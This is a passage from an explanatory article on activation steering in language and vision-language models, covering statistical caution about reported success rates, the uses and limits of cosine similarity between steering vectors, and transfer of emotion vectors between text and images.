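The high success rates also call for caution, because the team tried five strengths on each image and counted a success if any of them produced the intended change and left the rest of the description accurate. If each strength led to an independent guess between left and right, at least one would match the target 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The 26 successes out of 31 for the blinker are therefore weak evidence without random vectors for comparison. The results for pedestrians are more convincing, because a random disturbance is less likely to remove a person from a description and leave everything else accurate.

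### What cosine similarity can replace

Once researchers have a steering vector that works, they can use cosine similarity to test new vectors with fewer steering runs. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the cosine with the original vector predicted the effects of vectors from shuffled labels and of random vectors within the eight dimensions of greatest variation (rank correlation 0.84), though only for one behaviour at one layer. A new vector with a cosine of 0.95 to a tested one at the same layer will probably have a similar effect, so a few confirming runs may be enough.

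Cosines can also help researchers decide what to test first. If a steering vector has a clearly negative cosine with the refusal direction, that is a reason to test the steered model on harmful requests early. Braun measured the agreement among pair differences, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for other early signs of reliability, including noise and the shape of the activation clouds.

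Cosine similarity can't show that a steering vector works, because it doesn't measure the model's output. For the same reason, it can't replace tests of output quality, unrelated abilities or responses to harmless requests. In the driving study, probes for counting pedestrians and counting barrels pointed in more similar directions than probes for different concepts, but steering DriveFusionQA's pedestrian count still failed.

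A low cosine does not rule out a shared effect either, as transfer between text and images in unified models showed. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives a clearer example from Qwen3-VL, which accepts images but produces only text. The cosines between the model's text and image vectors for emotions were only 0.24 to 0.25.

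Adding the text vectors at the image positions raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of images and 4.77 on another, close to the increases from the image vectors. Text vectors also worked about as well as image vectors in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They had failed to change the object that LLaVA-Next described, so their effect may depend on the concept or the model. Both cases required steering the model to find out whether the text vector worked.
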